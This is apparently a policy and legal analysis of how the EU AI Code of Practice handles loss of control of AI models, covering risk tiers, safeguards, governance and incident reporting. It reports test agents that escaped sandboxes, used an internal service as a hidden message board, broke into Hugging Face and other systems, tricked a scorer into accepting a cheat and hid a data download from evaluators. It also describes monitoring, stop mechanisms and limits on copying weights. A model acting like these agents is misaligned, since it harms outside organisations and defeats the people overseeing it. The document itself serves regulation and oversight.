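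A state that adopts these rules could fix this fairly easily by having developers report, for each loss-of-control scenario, the highest failure rate compatible with their results and the share of test runs in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In the server example, the AI Office would then read "up to 3 incidents a year" where it might otherwise have read "unlikely".

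Due diligence also requires the state to seek out scientific information itself, and it cannot leave this entirely to the companies it supervises. AISI's self-replication tests show that a public body can develop methods in this field. The AI Office has started to buy similar expertise. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes a consortium that will develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments for the Office, but this work concerns cyber-attacks. Loss of control needs at least as much public research, because the tests for it are less mature and developers have less commercial reason to improve them.

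## Questions three and four: who sets the limit and which safeguards follow

Under Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the developer decides whether the estimated risk of losing control of its model is too high. It uses criteria that it has written itself and must justify to the AI Office. Article 55 does not specify who makes this decision or which criteria apply.

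### From risk tiers to a decision

The signatory sets out its criteria in its Framework. For loss of control it must:

1. define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached.
2. describe in outline the safeguards it would need at each tier.
3. explain how it will use the tiers to judge the risk, and why this ensures that the risk is acceptable.
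4. apply the criteria to the model with a safety margin.
5. go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, both for loss of control and for all systemic risks together.

The unreached tier makes the developer plan safeguards before it needs them. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the developer has to add another above it. The safety margin has to allow for the limits of the tests, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that fail because an attacker, or the model itself, gets around them.

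Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as release, so an unacceptable risk can stop a training run. If the risk is unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. These steps don't include halting training, so a developer might argue that it can keep training while it works on the safeguards. But this argument is weak, because the measure requires the developer to make the risk acceptable "prior to proceeding".

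A more serious problem is that tiers must refer to capabilities but need not refer to propensities. That makes sense for biological weapons, where a human attacker supplies the intention and the model only has to be able to help. Loss of control depends a lot on what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. A signatory must consider its propensity test results in its final decision, but it could define its tiers without them.

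### A tier worked through

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that want to follow the Code. It ties safeguards to tiers of capability, though METR warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient and that the Code does not prescribe the tiers. In the August 2025 version, the cyber-attack tier covers models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

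Before developing such a model, the company must have security that stops most attackers from stealing the weights, because a model can be stolen as soon as it exists. Before releasing the model, the company must also check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities.

A tier for loss of control can have the same structure. The following one is invented, for the agent from the previous section that maintains customers' servers:

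| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can copy itself to another server and start the copy |
| Measurement | It succeeds in at least half of its attempts in a sealed network, when told to try |
| Before further training | No internet connection in the training cluster, and a register of every copy of the weights |
| Before internal use | Automatic monitoring of all the model's actions, and human approval for each new server |
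| Before release | A stop command that reaches every copy, which the developer tests each month |

Suppose a quick check halfway through training gives 8 successes in 20 attempts, or 40%. The model seems to be below the 50% tier. But with so few attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 64%, so the model may already have reached it. The upper end falls below 50% only if there are five or fewer successes. A developer with a proper safety margin would therefore introduce the safeguards at six successes, or earlier if it suspected that better tools would improve the model's score.

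By the end of training, the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts and has clearly reached the tier. The developer must now decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the previous section, it could not rule out three serious incidents a year. If its criterion is one incident in ten years, it has to reduce that figure by a factor of 30.

The developer adds a second alarm that, like the first, misses 5% of unauthorised copies. If the alarms fail independently, the upper limit falls to 0.15 incidents a year. The developer also halves the number of jobs in which the agent may start servers, which lowers the limit to 0.075, and it releases the model. However, both alarms may miss a copy for the same reason, in which case the second adds little.

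If the criterion had been one incident a year, the second alarm alone would have been enough. The Code does not rule out either criterion, as long as the developer can justify it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their limits

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the Framework the company wrote under the Code. It has three tiers for loss of control, each combining how well the model works with how well it can evade control.

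| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, but below the level of human experts | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out; deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
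| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

The tiers contain no numbers, and OpenAI describes them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework, which may contain thresholds that the public cannot see. The summary describes safeguards only in general terms and does not tie them to particular tiers for loss of control. The Code requires the Framework to make this link, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's does.

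The two abilities in each tier need not develop together. A model might work at the tier 1 level but evade monitoring at the tier 3 level, and OpenAI does not explain how it would classify that model. The ability to evade control should count for more here, because a model of average ability that no monitor can catch is harder to control than a highly capable one that writes out its plans.

Tier 3 is also hard to measure because it begins where monitoring stops being reliable. A harmless model and a model that hides its behaviour perfectly would both produce clean results. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem by sometimes treating a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. Such caution is essential for a tier like this one and should be a firm rule.

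The framework covers, among other risks, a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it gives no figure for how likely such an incident may be before OpenAI considers the risk unacceptable.

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks AI self-improvement because it could make human control of AI harder. One indicator for the policy's highest threshold, "Critical", is that models improve from one generation to the next five times as fast as before, for several months. At that speed, seven months are enough for about three years of ordinary progress. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises this threshold and compares it with a twofold threshold at Anthropic. It adds that when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, it used external evaluators for the other categories it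 tracks but not for self-improvement.

The criticism of the timing is convincing, since a limit that takes effect after months of rapid acceleration comes too late to prevent it. The post calls the fivefold figure a "lagging" indicator, and the criticism would matter less if an earlier warning sign triggered the limit. The post instead proposes halting development once METR's time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. An independent judge would be an improvement, but METR's incompatible results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the measurement isn't ready.

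Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds relevant to loss of control, one for high-stakes sabotage by a model and one for the automation of AI research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, when a model reaches the sabotage threshold, Anthropic must give details of the model's capabilities and how the company monitors them. At the research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable".

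These commitments are less specific than those for chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic promises to maintain at least a defined level of protection, including filters, access controls and security, whatever its competitors do. For loss of control, it promises disclosure and effort. The difference probably reflects how little anyone knows about which safeguards would work, but that uncertainty should lead to a larger safety margin rather than a vaguer commitment.

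### Pledges to pause and actual pauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argues that the old pledge was never as firm as it seemed. Anthropic had always reserved the right to give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

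Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competition. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it must not continue developing a covered model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, even if a rival is catching up. But Anthropic also sets the criteria for what is acceptable. It could write them to permit what its old policy would have prohibited, though it would then have to defend them to the AI Office.

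The change in policy does not prove that Anthropic has breached the Code, because a developer can keep one policy for its own purposes and a separate Framework for regulators, as OpenAI does. Anthropic could withdraw its old pledge at any time, but if it withdrew from the Code, it would still have the duties in Article 55.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work several times in 2026:

- **July:** after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet.
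- **August:** it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.
- **September:** it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error.
- **Autumn:** it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

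OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first two pauses, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, gives the length of the September pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says more specifically that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This failure is very close to the Code's definition of loss of control, because people could not reliably direct the model.

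The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop. OpenAI admits that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. A government would now find it hard to argue that no company could survive a halt of a few weeks. A company might not survive a halt of a year, and the pauses do not show that one would accept it.

OpenAI's pauses are much weaker evidence that the Code works. The company attributes them to its own standards, and it decided for itself when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Some experts thought OpenAI should have acted on its own limit earlier. In July, several of them told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level, at which the company had pledged to pause development.

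OpenAI announced in August that one model, Astra, might be at this level for cyber-attacks, and *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it was. This does not prove the experts right, because they were talking about the models in the attack. But they had to infer from news of the attack whether OpenAI had reached its own limit, and only OpenAI could decide whether it had.

Astra went on sale with stronger safeguards two days after OpenAI confirmed the rating. Even OpenAI's highest level therefore sets conditions for release rather than banning it, and the Code's tiers work the same way. Neither system permanently prohibits developing any capability.

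OpenAI also concluded in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It now requires more evidence of good behaviour during training, because the July incident happened before the release of any new model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models but includes internal ones only "in some cases", so OpenAI's practice in 2026 goes further than the document it wrote for regulators. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its Framework when an incident suggests that the risks are not acceptable, and OpenAI's experience is a clear case for doing so.

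### When rivals are already as dangerous

Some developers' policies contain marginal-risk clauses, which let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model. Under these clauses, the developer considers only the risk that one more model adds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had adopted such a clause in April 2025. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but it would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model.

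At the Signatory Taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office said it would accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin adds that the Office expects strict evidence and procedures. Digital Magazin takes this to mean that a developer would have to document which rival model it is using for comparison and which checks it still carries out. The Office has not yet settled on a method for judging such claims.

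The main argument for these clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, its customers move to less careful competitors and the world is no safer. The argument against them is that each company can cite the others to justify lowering its standards, until all of them have done so and none feels responsible.

The case for a marginal-risk clause depends on the type of risk. If people can already get instructions for making a certain poison from one public model, a second model that provides the same instructions may add little danger. Loss of control is different because each model can escape independently. If each model has a 1% chance of escaping in a year, the chance that at least one of five escapes is almost 5%, so the fifth developer adds about as much risk as the first.

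The AI Office could therefore go further and reject marginal-risk clauses for loss of control altogether. Measure 4.2 supports this, since it refers to the risks "stemming from the model" and does not mention risks from competitors' models. Rejecting the clauses would put the careful company at a disadvantage, but a state, unlike a developer, can deal with that by applying the same limit to every developer under its jurisdiction.

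### Safety measures that withstand attack

If a model is too risky as it stands, Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations. They must withstand attacks, such as further training that removes the model's refusals or prompts that bypass them. The developer must also consider how it releases the model, because a filter on the company's servers has no effect once users can download the model and run it themselves.

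The Code lists eight examples of safety mitigations, and several of them suit loss of control:

- removing training data that could teach a model to give misleading accounts of its reasoning
- monitoring what goes into the model and what comes out
- widening access in stages as evidence from use comes in
- giving agents identification and special communication protocols, so that others can recognise and monitor them
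- defending the other safeguards against a model that tries to subvert them.

These measures are only examples, and a developer may choose others. This freedom is reasonable while the science is young. The Code still requires the developer to test whether its safeguards work in practice and to tell the AI Office about their limitations. For example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

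The list does not include a reliable way to shut the model down, although the Code's definition of loss of control includes losing that ability. OpenAI's "Control Room" shows that a stop mechanism is feasible. According to IT之家, it can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to provide its own switch. A state that adopts the EU rules should require such a mechanism and regular tests of it. The mechanism would not work for copies on other people's computers, which is one more reason to prevent such copies.

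OpenAI's new monitoring also indicates what is feasible. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity appearing in its monitoring system. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

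OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That is expensive, but a leading developer can clearly afford it. A government can cite this estimate when a company claims that close monitoring is impractical.

### Security against thieves and the model itself

Under Commitment 6, a developer must name the attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, these include insiders and outside groups that are not working for a state. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

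This standard is fairly precise and much easier to enforce than Article 55's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity. The attacker it describes is like a well-organised criminal gang, not the intelligence service of a large country. The developer must also consider "other expected threat actors". These should include foreign governments if its models are valuable enough, but the Code does not state this explicitly.

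The definition also measures attackers by human skill, but AI is changing what ten people can do. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. With a similar model, a gang could achieve far more for €1 million than it could without one. Developers must consider their models' current and expected capabilities when they set their security goal, so they should raise it accordingly.

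For loss of control, the most valuable idea in this part of the Code is that the model itself can be an insider threat. The definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by AI models as well as by humans, and names a model copying its own weights out of the company as an example. Developers must therefore protect the weights against the model as they would against a dishonest employee. Among other things, the Code has them:

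- keep a register of all devices and places where they store the weights
- encrypt the weights and raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- run models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments such as virtual machines
- check training data for signs of sabotage
- limit how fast data can leave systems that have access to the weights.

The last measure helps because it slows down any transfer of the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the weights out would take about 11 minutes and could finish before anyone responded to an alert. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about three months, which gives staff plenty of time to notice.

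A developer may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims if it explains this to the AI Office. The measures for model weights apply mainly to unreleased weights, and the whole commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

Sandboxing is the only measure listed specifically against a model copying itself out, but OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the setup. In September a model still got through, via the system that computers use to look up internet addresses.

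A signatory that now relied on a sandbox alone would probably fall short of the Code, because its security measures have to achieve the goal it has set. But regulators could enforce this more easily if the next version of the Code required separation from the internet and independent attempts to break out of the sandbox.

The Code also exempts a model from the security mitigations in Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker model. The exemption is harder to justify for self-copying, because the weaker model may resist correction even if the downloadable one is well behaved, and its escape would then be a new danger. The safety mitigations still apply to the weaker model, but a state should remove the exemption for measures against self-copying.

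### Responsibility in management

Safeguards also depend on whether anyone in the company has the authority to insist on them when a launch is close. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four tasks. A developer that adopts the following arrangement, as far as it suits the risks, is presumed to comply:

| Task | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
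| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
| Assurance: checking for the board that the system works | An internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate |

Separating the second and third tasks is the most useful part. The head of research has to answer for the risks of new models, but a different executive, whose success does not depend on launching them, assesses those risks. Both still report to the same chief executive, so the board's oversight matters too. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

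Measure 8.3 is a commitment to a healthy risk culture, but it lists only examples of what indicates one. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is one of these examples, so the Code's commitment to it is weaker than it may seem. EU whistleblower law still applies independently of the Code.

In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on these measures, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The report interprets the measure based on its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers developers a detailed checklist. If the AI Office adopts the checklist as guidance, signatories will have to take it seriously, because they have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance on the Act.

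The checklist alone may not show how much authority a company's oversight board has. At OpenAI, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that supplies the models in Europe, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The company does not explain in its public framework whether this board could stop a training run in the United States, or even a European launch that the parent company wanted. Without that power, the board could only advise. The AI Office should ask every foreign signatory who has the authority to stop a training run or a European launch.

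### Whether developers should set their own limit

Both questions depend on what risk counts as acceptable, because a developer needs only enough safeguards to meet its own criteria. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions it has little power over. The Code makes developers justify their criteria but leaves them room to decide how much to justify and what justification is adequate. A strict criterion that delayed a launch by three months could also cost a developer more than any fine it expects.

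But the developer has to write its criteria down before it releases the model and explain why they keep the risk acceptable. It must also name the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office sees every signatory's criteria and can ask why one company accepts a risk that another rejects. Developers also know far more about their models than any government does, so a limit the EU wrote in 2025 might have been badly out of date by 2026.

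The reply justifies letting developers write the technical tiers. It is less convincing on how much risk the public should bear, because developers' technical expertise gives them no special knowledge of that question. In the server example, criteria of one incident a year and one incident in ten years lead to different decisions on the same evidence. The Code gives the AI Office no figure for judging either criterion.

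The developer does not need the Office's approval before release, and it can change its criteria later if it records the change and the reasons. The duty to justify therefore constrains the developer only to the extent that the Office is willing to reject its justifications.

The Code partly answers the question about the limit for a state's duty of prevention. It requires a limit and makes developers stop if they find the risk too high. But unlike the water-quality standards in *Pulp Mills*, this limit comes from the company it binds. A state that hosts leading developers should set the outer limit itself and let them set the tiers below it.

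Such a limit could be a maximum yearly probability of a defined harm, for example a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model outside human control kills more than 50 people. The developer would have to show that it meets this limit. Nobody can yet measure such small probabilities reliably, so the state would also need a limit that inspectors can check. For example, it could ban further training of any model that has broken out of its test environment until an independent body has approved new safeguards.

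## Question five: who is warned when something goes wrong

When a safeguard fails, the people at risk can still protect themselves if someone warns them in time. Under Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office. To find these incidents, they must check sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, as well as doing their own monitoring. They must also tell customers and others how to report problems.

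### Deadlines for reporting

The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

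The Code counts several other deadlines in business days, so these deadlines are presumably in calendar days. They start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the incident occurs. The signatory must also report if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The Code excuses late reports in exceptional circumstances, which it does not define.

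The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of the model's role. It must also describe the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the developer doesn't have all this information yet, it must note what is missing and report anyway. This is sensible, because a developer that waited for all the information could easily miss a two-day deadline.

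The root-cause analysis can follow later. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks. The developer therefore largely determines when the 60 days begin.

Short deadlines for infrastructure and cyber-attacks make sense, since a failing power grid or a stolen model can do more damage each day. But "irreversible" is an odd condition for an urgent warning. In the earlier example of two cities without water for a week, the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible because the water came back. It would then have 15 days, instead of two, to report any serious harm to health or property.

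The table also has no entry for loss of control itself. If a model ignores shutdown commands for an hour but harms nobody, the developer has no deadline for reporting it.

### Whether a near miss counts

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

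Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) discusses the definition of a serious incident, but only for high-risk systems, and expressly excludes incidents with general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for those in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* welcomes the template as a concrete view of what developers must account for. Almost a year later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the law was still not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be.

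Developers have to report an incident only if some harm has happened. The Code uses "near miss" for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Commitment 9 requires developers to tell the AI Office about a near miss only as part of a report on a related serious incident. Developers must still take near misses into account when they identify risks, and reassess their Framework if a near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable.

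Suppose a model breaks out of its sandbox, and staff stop it before it leaves the company's network. The developer does not have to report this near miss to the AI Office. If the model also opened the files containing its own weights, the developer would probably have to report within five days, because the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes mere access. This is a poor place to draw the line for loss of control, because the escape shows that the isolation failed, whichever files the model opened.

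Cybersecurity breaches appear in the Code's reporting deadlines but not among the four harms in the Act. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict, so a developer could argue that a breach must be reported only if it leads to one of the four harms. This argument is fairly weak for signatories, who have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, but stronger for a developer that has not signed, since only the Act binds it.

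### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the trouble back to training runs two months earlier:

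- **12 May:** an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. Others found such notes and added their own, so the service became a message board.
- **26 May:** by this date, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around the same time.
- **27 June:** security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
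- **5 July:** staff discovered that Artifactory was compromised at administrator level. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** agents rebuilt the message board and regained access to the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them pass the test.

OpenAI's models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The post calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The incident was a loss of control under the Code's definition because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models.

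Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behavior (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

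This outside check is valuable, but it covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI set for the investigators. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June.

Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised at that point that it was dealing with the incident Hugging Face had disclosed. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

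### Whether OpenAI had to report it

If the Code's five-day deadline applied, it ran from 20 July to 25 July. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public well before then, but a blog post does not replace a report to the AI Office.

The deadline was arguably earlier. The Code does not require the victim of a breach to be another company, and one of its main examples, a model copying out its own weights, mostly concerns the developer's own security. If the takeover of Artifactory was a serious breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, one day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had connected this activity to its tests by then, although it says the leaders in charge of the response did not know how significant the messages between agents were.

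Commentators disagree about whether any EU duty applied, because the models were being tested. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, since Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and Article 55 applies to models on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euronews (2026), in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, treats the question as open.

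Whether OpenAI had a duty to report may depend on the model. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and the duty to report for that model depends on the unresolved dispute about internal use. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI already offered GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU at the time, the case for a duty to report is strong, because the exemption for testing before release no longer covered the model and Commitment 9 applies to the "entire model lifecycle".

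But the duty to report would then depend on which models OpenAI happened to be testing. If OpenAI had tested only the research model that week, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, and OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report it to the EU.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, according to Bastians and Herbosch. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of this kind (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The date of OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the 25 July deadline.

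### Breaches that came to light later

Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement came ten days after OpenAI's. Both cases raise the same legal question because models under test harmed outsiders.

The Australian government waited much longer for a warning. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September in an e-mail to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the e-mail, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, admitted that the company should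 have been much faster.

If the breach was serious enough for the Code's five-day deadline to apply, OpenAI would have had to report it by 5 September, even if it discovered the breach on the last day of August. It notified Australia five days after that. However, the Code sets no deadline for discovering a breach, and OpenAI took at least a month to discover this one.

Incidents are often discovered late. By October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them several months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one case, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not report this to its evaluators. In another, a model took hospital data from a government website after the site had blocked its first request. The model assigned to check the work did not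 consistently flag the violation.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. The company is searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, which will take months.

Another case tests the definition of a serious incident. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

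Nobody has demonstrated any theft or measurable harm in the wiki incident. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. OpenAI reported it anyway. When a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv, OpenAI had not filed an official report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. When the threshold is this unclear, the developer in effect decides which incidents to report.

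### Earlier warning or prevention

The reporting rules would not have warned Hugging Face any sooner. It discovered the attack itself, and OpenAI contacted the company as soon as OpenAI understood what had happened. The rules might have helped the AI Office somewhat more. After a first report on 25 July, the Code would have required an update by 22 August, only four days before OpenAI published its technical report. That update would have had to include the root cause if OpenAI knew it by then.

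The rules did not prevent the attack either. OpenAI had signed the Code, and the duties in Article 55 already applied, though the Commission could not yet enforce them.

A duty to report near misses would have had a better chance. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden internet access within five days of noticing it in late May, the AI Office would have known by early June, more than five weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The Office might not have understood the danger, since OpenAI's own staff did not. But it could have asked why supposedly isolated agents had reached the internet, and whether training should continue before someone answered that.

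The main objection is that developers would overwhelm the Office with trivial reports. Test agents constantly try things they are not supposed to do, and most of these attempts fail. The duty could therefore apply only when a model with systemic risk escapes an environment meant to contain it, or gains access to a network or system that its developer meant to keep closed to it. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. He recommends that the Commission clarify how developers should report incidents during testing before release.

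Commitment 9 could also help prevent incidents by making developers keep records. According to one of the Code's recitals, information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time the developer learns of it. OpenAI had this problem when one team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about it or did not see what it meant. A developer that collected such signals in one place would have a better chance of acting on them, whether or not it had to report them to the EU.

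Because the deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. A state could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor tests as they run. It could also require them to search the records of similar tests within a fixed period after any serious incident. OpenAI's review suggests that such searches are slow, so monitoring during the tests is more important.

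Incident reports may not give the Commission a complete picture. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had received reports but had no overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November, the AI Office therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Code requires a report on each serious incident but no regular list of all of them. Providing such a list would take developers little extra work, since they already have to keep the records.

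### Notice to the states at risk

If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach on time under the Code, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, not the Australian government. Article 55 and Commitment 9 mention only the AI Office and the national competent authorities of EU member states. Even within the EU, the words "as applicable" do not guarantee that the country where the harm occurred receives the report.

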